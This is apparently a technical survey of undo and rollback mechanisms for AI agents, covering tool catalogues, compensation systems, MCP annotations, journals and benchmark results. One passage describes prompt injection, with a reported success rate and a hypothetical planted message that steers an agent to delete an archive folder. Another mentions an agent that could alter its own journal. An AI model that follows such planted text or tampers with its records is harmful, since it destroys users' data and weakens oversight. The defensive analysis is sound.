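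The mapping takes the folder's location from the reply because many move commands behave differently when the destination already exists. If the archive had a folder called `alder`, the command might put the new one inside it, at `archive/alder/alder`. Undoing the move with the original destination argument would then move the wrong folder. The preconditions should prevent this, and using the reply is a second safeguard in case another program creates the folder just before the move. Requiring the parent folder to exist guards against a repeat of the Gemini CLI incident, in which the agent moved files into a folder it had failed to create.

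A move to a free path destroys nothing, so strictly speaking w is empty. The captured number and permissions are used only in the checks. The test does not compare the files' contents, because colleagues may have edited them since the move, and moving the folder back keeps those edits.

### Pairs of tools in RAC

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses much shorter entries. RAC is an add-on for existing agent programs that logs tool calls and, if a task fails beyond repair, runs a compensating call for each one. Each entry consists of a pair of tools and, optionally, an input mapping.

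A developer can supply both when setting up the agent. Alternatively, the tool's developer can declare the pair through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for describing tools to agents. RAC adds a field called `x-compensation-tool` to a tool's description that names another tool on the same server. For `book_flight`, the value is `cancel_flight`. The tool's developer has to declare the pair only once, and every agent that uses RAC can then read it.

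If the pair or the mapping is missing, RAC uses a language model to generate it. The MCP field can't hold a mapping, so a pair declared this way still relies on the model for its arguments. For the folder, the declaration would be `"x-compensation-tool": "move"`, and the model would have to infer that the two paths swap places, which it could probably do.

Overwriting a file is harder to undo because RAC takes the arguments of the compensating call from the recorded inputs and outputs of earlier calls. These include the file's old text only if the agent read the file first. RAC's declarations therefore work better for bookings and orders, where the reply contains the number needed to cancel, than for edits.

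The pairs also lack preconditions, time limits and a test of success. RAC marks a call as compensated once the compensating call runs without an error. Perera and colleagues had the model find both the pairs and the mappings in most of their experiments, so their results are weak evidence about declared pairs.

### Classes, argument rules and capture

Waghmare and Sufi built their system, Reversibility Classes, for the earlier decision of whether the agent may act without asking. The system assigns each call to one of five classes.

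| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act |
| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state, the authority to write it back, and no outside observers | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
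| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes all changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act without explicit authorization |

The registry, which is the system's catalogue, covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. In its draft labels, which AI helped to write, 333 tools are in R0. Of the 203 that change something, 31 are in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By these labels, fewer than a quarter of those 203 have a dependable undo or compensation.

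Each tool has a base class that reflects the broadest effect it can have. Ordered rules pick out calls whose arguments make them less dangerous, and the first rule that matches decides the class. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the base class stands. Waghmare and Sufi advise that a rule should lower the class only for a narrowly defined safe form, not merely because the call contains no dangerous word. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

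A firm that saves prior state can lower the class of a call to R1 through what the specification calls a capture contract, which declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The system needs confirmation that the capture succeeded before the call runs; otherwise, the call returns to its original class. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files by making the capture unavailable. Each time, the edit returned to R4 and the system withheld it. The contract covers only the state it names, so a backup of one file does not lower the class of an edit that also triggers a payment.

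The classifier can require a firm to confirm that a copy of `settings.yaml` exists, but other software has to make the copy and run the inverse, which writes it back. RAC does run compensations, but it has no classes for deciding which calls an agent may make.

### Undo stubs and undo contexts in NaSh

The two designs above put the entry on the agent's side or in a tool's description. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) would instead give much of the work to the service that carries out the action.

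NaSh is a design for a shell, a program for giving a computer commands, that accepts requests in ordinary language. A shell command can change almost any file, so nobody could list in advance what to save for each one. NaSh would save the old version of every file that a command modifies, in a separate layer called an inverse overlay. Changes would go straight to the real files, where other programs can see them, and the user could later restore the old versions or discard them to free space. This supplies w for local files without a catalogue entry, but it can't do so for calls to outside services.

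For those calls, Gyawali and colleagues propose that services offer "undo stubs" and "undo contexts". An undo stub is a server routine that reverses a particular operation and is written by the same developer as the operation. An undo context is data that the server returns with its reply, containing the limits on undoing that particular call, such as a deadline, and the information needed to start the undo.

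Contexts can be combined when one service calls others. Suppose a travel service books a flight at 10:00 that the customer can cancel for 24 hours, and at 10:05 a car that the customer can cancel for 30 minutes. The deadlines are 10:00 the next day and 10:35 the same day. The travel service returns the earlier one, 10:35, because after that nobody can undo the whole trip. In general, the combined deadline is

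D = min(d₀, d₁, …, dₙ)

where d₀ is the service's own deadline and the others belong to the services it called. If one of those calls has no undo, neither does the combined operation. Taking the minimum also throws information away. At 11:00 the customer could still cancel the flight, but an agent that received only the combined deadline would not know this.

The server is well placed to fill in these fields because it has details, such as whether a storage container keeps old versions or when payroll will run, that someone writing a general catalogue has to guess or look up. But unlike a catalogue entry, which is available beforehand, an undo context arrives with the reply, after the action has taken effect and too late to stop an agent from doing something irreversible. Gyawali and colleagues present stubs and contexts as ideas for future services and report no implementation.

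### What MCP's hints can express

Today an agent usually learns about a tool's effects from four optional hints in MCP. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains in a blog post, each is either true or false:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing (false by default).
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it (true by default).
- `idempotentHint`: it is safe to repeat the call with the same arguments (false by default).
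- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties or systems (true by default).

None of the hints specifies an inverse, a piece of state to save or a deadline. The official list of changes in the protocol's latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, includes no changes to the hints (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

The destructive hint is the one most relevant to undo, but it is a poor guide to whether an undo exists. Sending an email only adds something, but it can't be undone once the recipient has read it. Overwriting Alder's retention setting is destructive, and restoring the saved value of 90 reverses it.

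Waghmare and Sufi measured how much is lost when a client has only the hints. They translated the hints into their five classes. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that deals with outside parties becomes R4. The remaining tools become R3 if destructive and R1 if not, so no combination of hints produces R2. They found hints to compare for 481 of the 536 tools, and in 118 of those cases (24.5 per cent) the resulting class differed from the registry's draft label. The hints gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33.

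The hints and the registry's labels agree less than the overall figure suggests, because most of the matches are tools that only read. Of the 178 comparable tools that the registry labels R1 or above, the hints give the same class for 83 (47 per cent), and 73 of those are R4. The hints match the labels for only 10 of the 80 tools labelled R1, R2 or R3, where the details of an undo matter most. The labels are drafts, so a disagreement does not show which side is wrong. The choice between hints and labels would change whether an agent asks for approval for 61 tools. It would ask only when using the hints for 41 of them, and only when using the labels for the other 20.

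A server can attach more than the four hints to a tool. The Model Context Protocol schema gives tools a `_meta` field, which accepts data of any structure under a key such as `com.example/undo`. A whole catalogue entry would fit there, but the project points out that ordinary clients ignore keys they do not recognize. RAC's `x-compensation-tool` has the same limitation. According to the project's page on its work, an interest group is also considering whether a tool's replies should carry annotations. A server could then use them to return something like NaSh's undo contexts.

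Trust is another obstacle. The Model Context Protocol's reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that clients should never make decisions about a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server. The blog post also distinguishes hints, which are useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true. By that standard, a declared inverse is a contract, because running the wrong one can do new damage. The project recommends enforcing contracts elsewhere, such as in the software that runs the agent.

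### Actions that the catalogue does not list

No catalogue covers every tool, so each system needs a default for unlisted calls, and RAC and Reversibility Classes have opposite ones. If RAC finds no compensation for a call, even after querying a model, it treats the call as having had no side effects. Reversibility Classes puts an unlisted call in R4, unless a trusted server's hints justify a lower class.

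If the tool that deleted Alder's storage volume were unlisted, Reversibility Classes would require the agent to ask the manager before the deletion, while RAC would let it delete the volume straight away. In a later rollback, a model might suggest `create_volume` as the compensation, which would produce an empty disk. If the model suggested nothing, RAC would treat the deletion as harmless and carry on with the other calls.

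Perera and colleagues defend their choice with the example of a `print` command, which cannot be undone. They argue that raising an error every time an agent printed something would make the system unusable. They add that no compensation system can help if a call has side effects but no compensation. That is true once the call has run, but a default that applies before the call can prevent the damage. Instead of raising an error, RAC could also list the calls for which it found no compensation in its report to the user. Perera and colleagues leave other solutions to future work, such as letting the user decide or asking a model whether the call has side effects.

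The cautious default also makes agents ask for permission unnecessarily. By the registry's own labels, 62 per cent of its tools have no effect, yet an agent with an empty catalogue would have to ask before using any of them. Trusted read-only hints would avoid many of these requests, because they distinguish `print` from `delete_volume` without anyone writing an entry.

For some tools, no entry can replace the default. *Revoco* deliberately classes arbitrary shell commands and database statements as "unknown" because nobody can tell in advance what they will do. Its starter policy sends all these calls to a person. Its maintainer sees this as a reason to give agents specific tools instead of a shell.

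## The case for a closed catalogue, its objections and mixed designs

The case for a closed catalogue rests on five premises:

- The misreading that caused an error can also spoil the undo that the model writes for it.
- An inverse often needs information that somebody has to save before the action.
- People can review and test a declared inverse in advance.
- A model that may issue any reversing call has the power to destroy things, and text that it has read could steer it.
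- A fixed procedure behaves the same way each time.

The usual conclusion is that an agent should undo its actions only with listed inverses that a person has written. The premises support restricting the agent to a list much better than they support requiring a person to write the inverses.

### Repeating the original misreading

In the Alder example, the agent took "close the project" to mean the whole project when the manager meant only its first phase. Suppose she tells the agent that it changed too much and should put things right. If it still treats the project as finished, it may move the folder back but leave the backup retention at 0, since a finished project hardly needs backups. A catalogue entry for the settings edit would restore the saved value of 90 regardless of what the agent had concluded about Alder.

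There is little direct evidence of this failure. Vanlightly inferred it from two incidents. The models in Dokme and colleagues' experiment mostly inherited other models' errors, so their low scores show poor repair skills rather than a persistent misreading. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) has the same limitation. It tested how well agents that operate a computer through its screen could return to an earlier state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA, the strongest agents tested, had limited success, and the strongest open-source one, EvoCUA-32B, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average.

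Even with a catalogue, somebody still has to notice the error and choose which actions to undo. If the agent makes that choice, its misreading of the manager's request can affect the rollback too. WSO2's *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?* acknowledges this limit in RAC, the add-on that logs tool calls and runs compensations. If an agent gives a wrong answer but no error appears, nothing triggers a rollback.

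### Saving information before the action

The need for saved information follows from the mathematics of inverses, and one experiment shows what happens without it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) studied an agent whose prompt an optimizer keeps rewriting. When the researchers restored a saved copy of the old prompt, the agent's behaviour matched the original to within one task in 20. They then hid the old prompt and asked the optimizer to write an undo, but the resulting prompts did not restore the original behaviour. The two methods differed by about 0.16 on the study's measure of agreement. Repeated runs of the unchanged agent scored at least 0.95 against each other on the same measure.

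This compares having the old prompt with not having it, which is close to, but not the same as, comparing the two sources of undo. A person who had never seen the prompt could not have rewritten it either.

The premise therefore supports deciding on the undo beforehand, since whoever saves the information has to know what the inverse will need. Either a person or a model can decide. For example, before writing 0 into `settings.yaml`, a model could read the file and record that the undo is to write 90. Software can sometimes save the information without anyone choosing an inverse, as NaSh would by keeping the old version of every modified file. The premise only rules out a rollback that the model starts working out only after the error, with nothing saved.

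### Review and testing in advance

Testing can expose a faulty inverse before an agent relies on it. For example, Waghmare and Sufi tested Git's soft reset on a small repository and found that it did not restore the merge markers.

A test is informative only if the expected result comes from somewhere other than the entry. Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of their argument rules, and the classifier passed them all. But they had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are right. They found the merge problem only because they ran the real tool and looked at the repository.

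People can test a model's undo in the same way if the model writes it before the action. This premise does support a closed list, because testing one inverse gives no assurance about a call that nobody has listed or tried.

### Text that steers the undo

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the web pages, emails or documents a language model reads, and models sometimes follow them. Waghmare and Sufi analysed 949 recorded runs in which testers had planted such instructions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the attack succeeded in 47 of them. The attacks targeted ordinary tool calls. No study seems to have tested whether planted text can steer an undo, although a model issues reversing calls in the same way as any others.

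Suppose a message in the "Alder weekly" thread says that anyone reopening the project must first delete the archive folder. A model that reads the thread while writing its own rollback might delete the folder. The message would not affect a program that runs the catalogue entry for the move, because the program takes the source and destination paths from the record of the original call.

However, if the agent keeps a general delete tool for its normal work, the planted message can still lead it to use that tool. Restricting the undo protects against this only if the agent has no such tools, or if the rollback runs with permissions the agent lacks. A listed inverse can also do damage if it runs at the wrong time, as when it restores an attacker's account.

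*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a narrower arrangement, in which the agent has a rollback tool that accepts only a reason, and the request itself cannot change anything. The agent is instructed to call the tool when, for example, its recent actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption that now looks wrong. Planted text might still lead the agent to request a rollback, but it could not supply the commands.

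### Doing the same thing each time

Waghmare and Sufi repeated all 32 of their Git and SQLite observations from fresh copies and got the same outcomes, including the failures, and the same final states. This regularity makes an earlier test useful for predicting later runs.

Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restored to a checkpoint generates slightly different requests when it runs again. An outside service then treats a repeated payment as a new one and may charge for it again.

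A fixed procedure also repeats its errors, so a wrong entry that many firms share will fail at all of them. The same steps can have different results if the system has changed, so an entry needs preconditions.

The premises therefore support an undo that is written and independently tested before the action, and that software runs from a fixed list with limited permissions. None of the premises requires a human to write the undo.

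### Shells, changing tools and the cost of entries

One objection to a closed catalogue is that an agent with a shell can type commands that no list anticipates. Asking permission for every unlisted call is safe, but it would constantly interrupt an agent that works mainly through a shell. Narrower tools or automatically saved files would reduce the interruptions, though saved files do not help with a command that sends data elsewhere. The objection still holds for agents meant to use a shell freely and without supervision.

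Entries also become outdated when a vendor renames an argument or changes what a command does. Waghmare and Sufi tie their results to one fixed version of their registry, in which 29 of the 536 tools belong to archived servers. Fixing the version makes clear which tools an entry describes, but it doesn't keep the entry current. A firm could record the tool version it tested and treat the call as unlisted after an update. This works well for software on the firm's own machines, but an online service can change without announcing a new version. The current documentation may then give a model more accurate information than an old entry would.

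The effort of writing entries is harder to assess. Perera and colleagues argue that nobody can write recovery code for agents that decide their steps as they go, because the developer would have to anticipate every possible path. That is a good argument against writing separate recovery code for each workflow, but a catalogue needs only one entry per tool, whatever order the tools run in, unless they interact.

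To guide the people who write entries, Kang and colleagues provide a list of questions, and the first "yes" decides how the curator classifies a tool:

- Does another tool exactly undo this one?
- Does the tool reverse its own effect under some condition?
- Does an inverse exist that leaves a known cost, such as a fee?
- Does the call use up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use voucher?
- Does it deliver something to an outsider or hand the case to a person?

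Kang and colleagues' airline catalogue contains no tool that exactly undoes another. For example, booking again after a cancellation creates a new reservation number, so it counts only as compensation. They did not measure how long the catalogue entries took to write or how many contained errors.

### When entries are wrong

To check the labels in their own registry, Waghmare and Sufi drew a sample of 150 tools. Sufi classified 148 of them and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Sufi's class matched the registry's draft label for 75 of the 148 tools (50.7 per cent). Sufi put another 67 in a higher class, meaning that their effects are harder to undo, and 6 in a lower one.

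This is not an accuracy rate of 51 per cent, because nobody has established that the review is right where it differs from the registry. An AI system had helped to draft the registry and also proposed most of the new ratings, 139 of which Sufi approved in batches. At least one proposal was careless, classing a browser search tool as having no effect although it has an option to write its output to a file.

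The sample was not representative either, because it contained every tool labelled restorable (R1) or compensable (R2) but only 34 of the 333 labelled as having no effect. Some of the differences came from unsettled questions of definition, such as whether to assume that an outsider has seen a change.

The review still casts doubt on the labels that matter most to an undo. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable in the registry, yet Sufi put only two tools in that class. If the stricter reading is right, very few of these tools have an exact undo that the agent can run on its own authority.

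Supporters of catalogues can reply that anyone can inspect a declared entry and that one correction benefits every user, but somebody has to find the mistake first. Kang and colleagues point out that an entry which lists an inverse but omits an irreversible effect can lead their system to approve a call it should have refused. A firm therefore has good reason to trust an entry that has passed a test on the real tool more than one that somebody has only read.

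### Declared entries first, the model second

Several designs combine a catalogue with a model. In RAC, declared pairs take precedence over the model's suggestions. Perera and colleagues say in one passage that RAC reads the tool descriptions supplied through MCP before the agent's own configuration, and in another that it reads the configuration first. The order matters if a firm wants to override a vendor's pair. In both versions, RAC queries the model only if neither source provides a pair.

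WSO2 recommends declaring pairs of actions and inverses through MCP and letting the model fill in the arguments. This saves labour, but a correctly chosen inverse can still do the wrong thing if an argument is wrong, and the model cannot look up a value that nobody saved.

Kang and colleagues use the model earlier, to draft catalogue entries from a tool's documentation. Their system, POLAR, searches for a sequence of inverses before it allows a call, and it does not use a draft until a human curator has promoted it. In the drafting prompt, they warn the model that the documentation may contain planted instructions, such as a claim about which entry is correct. So an attacker who cannot influence the rollback might still try to influence the catalogue. Kang and colleagues have not tested this defence, and their experiments did not use the drafting step. The human check may also be weak if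 curators approve drafts in batches, as Sufi did with the proposed ratings.

### EvoUndo: the model writes, a program checks

Software can take over much of the checking. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that modify their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and other software around the model. For each change, the model also writes an undo, a list of the parts the change affects, and a program that captures the prior state.

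A verifier records the starting state, makes the change, runs the undo and compares the result with the starting state. It repeats this from many starting states, because an undo that works from one may fail from another. In the main experiment, an undo had to work on all 10 states whose results were visible to the model and on at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden sets, one of which contained unfamiliar structures such as deeper file paths. The verifier independently records what changed, so the model can't pass by leaving an effect off its list. When Sah and colleagues deliberately left effects off 300 lists, the verifier caught every omission.

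Across 600 tasks, the model produced 478 changes that improved the agent, but the undo failed for 197 of them (41 per cent). Sah and colleagues then gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b four attempts to repair each failed undo, with feedback from the verifier, and it repaired none. It had earlier repaired up to 117 of 120 undos that the researchers had damaged on purpose, so testing on planted faults again made recovery look much easier than it was.

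The main obstacle was the set of operations the model was allowed to use. EvoUndo rejects any undo containing a step outside a fixed "recovery language". The original language could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, but even a solver program with privileged information could use it to write a working undo for only 48 of the 197 changes. Sah and colleagues then added operations for files, network connections, event listeners and middleware (software that each request passes through), along with ways to combine them in order. This table shows how many failed undos gpt-oss-120b then repaired.

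| Feedback to the model | Original language | Extended language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of defect only | 0 of 197 | 180 of 197 |
| Exact places and values left wrong | 38 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

The recovery language is also a closed catalogue, but its entries are small operations that the model combines into an undo. Adding operations to that catalogue helped far more than giving the model better feedback. Both changes also helped in a smaller replication on 96 tasks with another model, Qwen3.8-27B. Detailed feedback had reduced gpt-oss-120b's success with the extended language, but this did not happen with Qwen3.8-27B.

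On 300 new tasks, raising the number of visible test states from 2 to 20 cut the rate of wrongly accepted undos from 16.8 per cent to zero. But the share of tasks that ended with an accepted, working undo also fell, from 49.7 to 35.0 per cent, because the stricter test rejected some good undos.

Sah and colleagues found that EvoUndo recovered fewer tasks than a simpler method, which takes snapshots of only the parts that a change affects. When later changes had touched other parts of the harness, the snapshots recovered 300 of 300 tasks and EvoUndo recovered 243. When later changes had touched the same part, the snapshots recovered 159 and EvoUndo 131. The snapshots recovered every task that EvoUndo did. All this state was in memory and easy to copy, so a synthesized undo might still be useful where copying is impossible, but the experiments do not show that it is. They also left out outside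 services, so they provide no evidence about undoing emails or payments.

### Planning over declared cloud operations

A planner, which is a search program, can also work out an undo on demand without a language model. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, built a system that does this for Amazon's cloud. People describe once what each cloud operation requires and what it changes. The planner then searches for a sequence of these operations that leads from the current state to the desired one.

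An administrator sets a checkpoint, and the system records the state of the machines, disks and network addresses. When the administrator asks for a rollback, the system reads the current state and the planner searches for a way back to the checkpoint. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning*, a later article on this approach, attributes the difficulty to cloud customers' limited visibility and only indirect control. They cannot copy an old state back into Amazon's systems and must restore it through the operations that Amazon offers.

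Running stored inverses in reverse order, as a saga does, can fail in this setting. Suppose somebody changes a scaling rule and Amazon starts two extra machines as a result. If the undo terminates the machines while the new rule is in force, the rule will start replacements, so the undo has to restore the old rule first. A list of the administrator's past calls also would not include the two machines, because none of those calls created them.

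Reversing one action may also take several steps. In an example from Weber and colleagues, somebody terminates a machine that has a public address. The planner proposes undeleting the machine, starting it and reattaching the address. Undeleting is possible because the system intercepts deletions and only marks resources as deleted until the administrator commits the changes. The planner also prepares backup plans in case a step fails.

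*Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) added a check that can run before anybody acts. For each operation, the check covers the possible starting states and results, and uses a planner to look for a way to undo each result. If the planner finds none, the system can warn the administrator and identify the cause. The prototype checked 35 operations, solving 1,330 planning problems in 11 seconds. Running a ten-step undo plan took about 145 seconds.

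If every operation passes, Weber and colleagues have a formal guarantee that any sequence of them can be undone. The guarantee depends on how accurately the cloud is described. For the timed check, they removed unrecoverable failures and a few properties from that description and added the postponed deletion. An administrator also has to say which properties matter, since no plan can restore a machine's old identification number or creation time.

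The planner reduces the work of curation, because people describe single operations and the search finds the combinations. It also takes the current state into account, which a stored inverse does only through its preconditions. A language model could request such a rollback without choosing any of its steps. But people still have to write the descriptions and keep them up to date.

### How RAC performed against other agents

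Perera and colleagues claim that, on complex problems, RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both time and tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the best recovery methods based on language models. Three of the four authors work for WSO2, the software company that promotes RAC, so the comparison is worth examining in detail.

Perera and colleagues added RAC to an ordinary LangGraph agent, which chooses one step at a time. When a call failed, RAC first retried it, then looked for an alternative, and finally compensated for all the completed actions. The researchers compared this agent with the plain agent, the plain agent with a prompt explaining how to recover from failures, and SagaLLM. All four had the same tools, including those for cancelling actions, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests. The researchers ran each problem three times. The published SagaLLM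 code did not run properly, and its developers did not reply to a request for help, so Perera and colleagues repaired it. The repaired version's results may differ from the original's.

The first tests used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves customers. An agent succeeds if it either completes the task or declines it without leaving side effects. The table gives the success rate, the time and the tokens used.

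| Tasks | Agent alone | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 82%, 52 s, 48k | 82%, 69 s, 62k | 97%, 76 s, 80k | 97%, 50 s, 77k |
| Retail | 90%, 28 s, 49k | 91%, 30 s, 52k | 98%, 65 s, 71k | 100%, 22 s, 66k |
| Telecom | 45%, 16 s, 49k | not reported | 100%, 32 s, 100k | 99%, 58 s, 176k |

RAC was faster than SagaLLM on the airline and retail tasks but used almost as many tokens. On the telecom tasks, RAC took about 1.8 times as long and used 1.8 times as many tokens. These results do not contradict the claimed gain, because Perera and colleagues count the τ²-bench tasks among the easier problems. The extra time and tokens also have a good explanation, since RAC completed 99 per cent of the telecom tasks, while SagaLLM completed only 2 per cent and declined most of the rest.

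The large savings come from five harder planning problems in another benchmark, REALM-Bench, where SagaLLM used between 1.7 and 26 times as many tokens as RAC and took 8 to 43 times as long. But the ordinary agent also solved all five problems in every run, usually with token use and time similar to RAC's. The savings therefore show that SagaLLM's advance planning uses many tokens and takes a long time, but they show little about how well RAC undoes actions. Perera and colleagues also report inconsistent results for one of these problems. RAC succeeds in three out of three runs in one table and one out of three in another.

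Perera and colleagues then wrote three problems containing failures that the agent was not warned about. In problem 12, the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down temporarily, so it only has to retry. In problem 13, the breakdowns are permanent and the agent has to stop cleanly. In problem 14, the agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the other two. They ran these problems with Gemini and with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The table gives the successes out of three for each model, Gemini first.

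| Problem | Agent alone | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, temporary breakdowns | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| 13, permanent breakdowns | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| 14, failed group booking | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

With Gemini, RAC succeeded in 8 of 9 runs and SagaLLM in 4. With GPT-5.4, RAC and the ordinary agent with a recovery prompt each succeeded in 6. A better model may therefore remove much of RAC's advantage, though nine runs are too few to be sure.

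Of the three problems, only the group booking always requires undoing completed actions. RAC completed it twice with Gemini and never with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucination. In these runs, RAC relied on the model to find the compensations. Testing a version of RAC with handwritten mappings would show whether declared entries prevent such failures, but Perera and colleagues report no result for that version on this problem. They ran both versions with Gemini on seven problems, and both succeeded in all 21 runs, but few of those runs needed any compensation.

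### The missing direct comparison

A direct test would give a declared catalogue and a model the same errors and the same saved information, then count how often each restores the state. The evaluations of RAC, POLAR and EvoUndo do not do this. Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a system based on a compensation registry, but they scored how well the agents completed their tasks and did not run the inverses. *UndoBench* measures recovery separately from skill at the task. In its main test, agents passed a control version of the task 2,406 times and recovered in 1,124 of those cases (46.7 per cent). That figure does not distinguish declared inverses from undos written by a model.

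There may therefore be no published head-to-head test of undo success yet. Dokme and colleagues' saved error states would suit such a test, because each is already labelled with whether a fix is known.

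## Recording actions and running the undo

A catalogue entry describes how to undo one kind of call. Other software must record each call in a journal while the agent works, and use that journal to run the inverses in a safe order when something goes wrong. The journal durably stores each action, its arguments, its result and the state captured before it ran.

### Before and after a call

For the edit to `settings.yaml`, the software would do the following:

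1. Find the catalogue entry and check its preconditions.
2. Read Alder's current retention value, 90, and save it.
3. Write a journal record with the call, its arguments and the saved value, and give it the status "pending".
4. Send the call.
5. Add the reply and the file's new version number to the record, and change the status to "completed".

The software has to write the record to durable storage before it sends the call. If it acted first and crashed before writing the record, the retention would be 0 and the journal would not show why. If it recorded the action as completed before sending the call, a crash could leave a record of something that never happened. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which examines agents restored to earlier checkpoints, gives the example of payments, where the first mistake can make an agent pay twice and the second can make it skip a payment that hasn't been made.

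A "pending" record avoids both mistakes. *AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a crash then never leaves an effect without a record, so a missing record means nothing happened, while a pending record means the effect may have happened.

AtomicFaaS does this for short programs that a cloud provider runs on request, whether or not they involve AI. It logs each outgoing call, and if the program fails, a separate program runs inverses from a closed catalogue. Heisterberg and colleagues tested it on a trip-booking program with simulated services. They made one service at a time refuse its call, or killed the program mid-call. Handwritten compensation code inside the program worked after a refusal, except that it could not recall an email. When they killed the program, the compensation code stopped too. AtomicFaaS left no effects behind in any of these runs, because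 its log and undo program ran elsewhere and it held the email until the bookings had succeeded. The logging added about one millisecond per call.

An agent's journal should also be kept outside the process that runs the agent. It should probably be out of reach of the agent's tools, since an agent that can edit any file could damage its own journal.

### Write-ahead logging in databases

A database changes data in memory first and copies it to disk later, sometimes before the transaction has committed. Write-ahead logging requires the log record of a change to reach durable storage before the change itself reaches the disk. This rule is one of the principles of ARIES, a recovery algorithm that IBM's Db2 and Microsoft's SQL Server use. Each log record has a sequence number, the information needed to repeat the change, the information needed to undo it, and a pointer to the previous record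 of the same transaction.

After a crash, ARIES reads the log to find out which transactions were unfinished. It then repeats any logged changes that are missing from the disk, including those of unfinished transactions, so that the database is exactly as it was at the crash. Finally, it follows the pointers backwards and undoes the unfinished transactions.

An agent's journal can use the same recording rule and backward pass as ARIES, but repeating missing changes is harder. Each database page carries the sequence number of the last change made to it, so ARIES can check whether a logged change reached the page. Mail servers and payment services usually offer nothing comparable, so repeating a payment that the journal lists as pending may charge the customer twice.

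### RAC's three algorithms

Perera and colleagues set out the run-time behaviour of RAC in three algorithms, given here in simplified form. The first runs around every tool call:

```
call_tool(tool, arguments):
    record = new record(tool, arguments, status = "pending")
    add record to the journal
    result = run tool with arguments
    if result is an error:
        record.status = "failed"
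        report = handle_failure(record, error)
        add report to the model's context
        return report
    record.result = result
    record.status = "completed"
    check record for errors that the tool did not report
    return result
```

The second decides what to do about an error:

```
handle_failure(record, error):
    if the error may be temporary:
        retry the call, pausing between attempts
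        if a retry works, return its result
    ask the model for an alternative call and run it
    if the alternative works, return its result
    report = roll_back()
    return the error and report, so the model can replan
```

The third undoes the completed actions:

```
roll_back():
    graph = dependencies between actions, rebuilt from the journal
    plan = actions in graph, dependent actions first
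    for each record in plan:
        find the compensating tool
        take its arguments from the recorded arguments and result
        run it
        if it fails, stop and report the error to the user
        record.status = "compensated"
    return a report of the rollback
```

RAC writes its record before the call, as write-ahead logging requires, but none of the three algorithms captures prior state. The retry in the second algorithm is also risky because a timeout looks like a temporary error, but the call may have taken effect, and a retry would repeat it. If the retries also fail, the record has the status "failed". Because the rollback is meant for completed actions, it may then fail to undo a call that took effect.

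Perera and colleagues write that RAC reverses the dependency graph to order the compensations, but their pseudocode shows only a topological sort, which normally puts an action before the ones that depend on it. A programmer who copied the pseudocode could run the compensations in the wrong order.

RAC also rolls back everything in its journal. Perera and colleagues argue that a partial rollback would rarely help, because RAC has already retried and looked for alternatives by then. They leave partial rollback to future research. It would matter for an agent that does several unrelated jobs in one session, since a failure in the last job would make RAC undo the others too.

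### Why the last action comes first

As with sagas, the software has to undo actions in reverse order, because each undo needs to start from the state its action left. A mistake in the order can go unnoticed.

Suppose the agent first lowers Alder's retention from 90 days to 30 and later from 30 to 0. The journal holds 90 as the prior value for the first edit and 30 for the second. If the software undoes the second edit before the first, it writes 30 and then 90, which is correct. If it undoes them in the opposite order, it writes 90 and then 30. Both calls succeed without an error, but retention is left at 30 days instead of 90.

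When two actions do not affect each other, such as moving the Alder folder and archiving the mail thread, the software can undo them in either order. It only has to undo an action before undoing anything that action depended on.

Parallel calls make this harder, because they may not take effect in the order the agent sent them. Suppose an agent sends two calls at once, the first renaming `plan.txt` to `plan-old.txt` and the second writing a new `plan.txt`. If the write takes effect first, it replaces the original text, and the rename then moves the new text to `plan-old.txt`. A rollback in reverse order of sending first undoes the write, which puts the original text back in `plan.txt`. It then undoes the rename, which moves the new text back to `plan.txt` and overwrites the original.

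One solution is to avoid parallel calls. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a runtime that waits for each outside call to finish before sending the next, so the effects happen in the order the calls were sent, but the agent runs more slowly. Another solution is to track dependencies. According to *Janus* (2026), a system called Atomix compensates in reverse order of dependency. Software can detect some dependencies from the journal, for instance when two calls name the same file or one call's argument comes from another's result. It can't easily detect that a model chose an action because of something it read in the reply to an earlier one.

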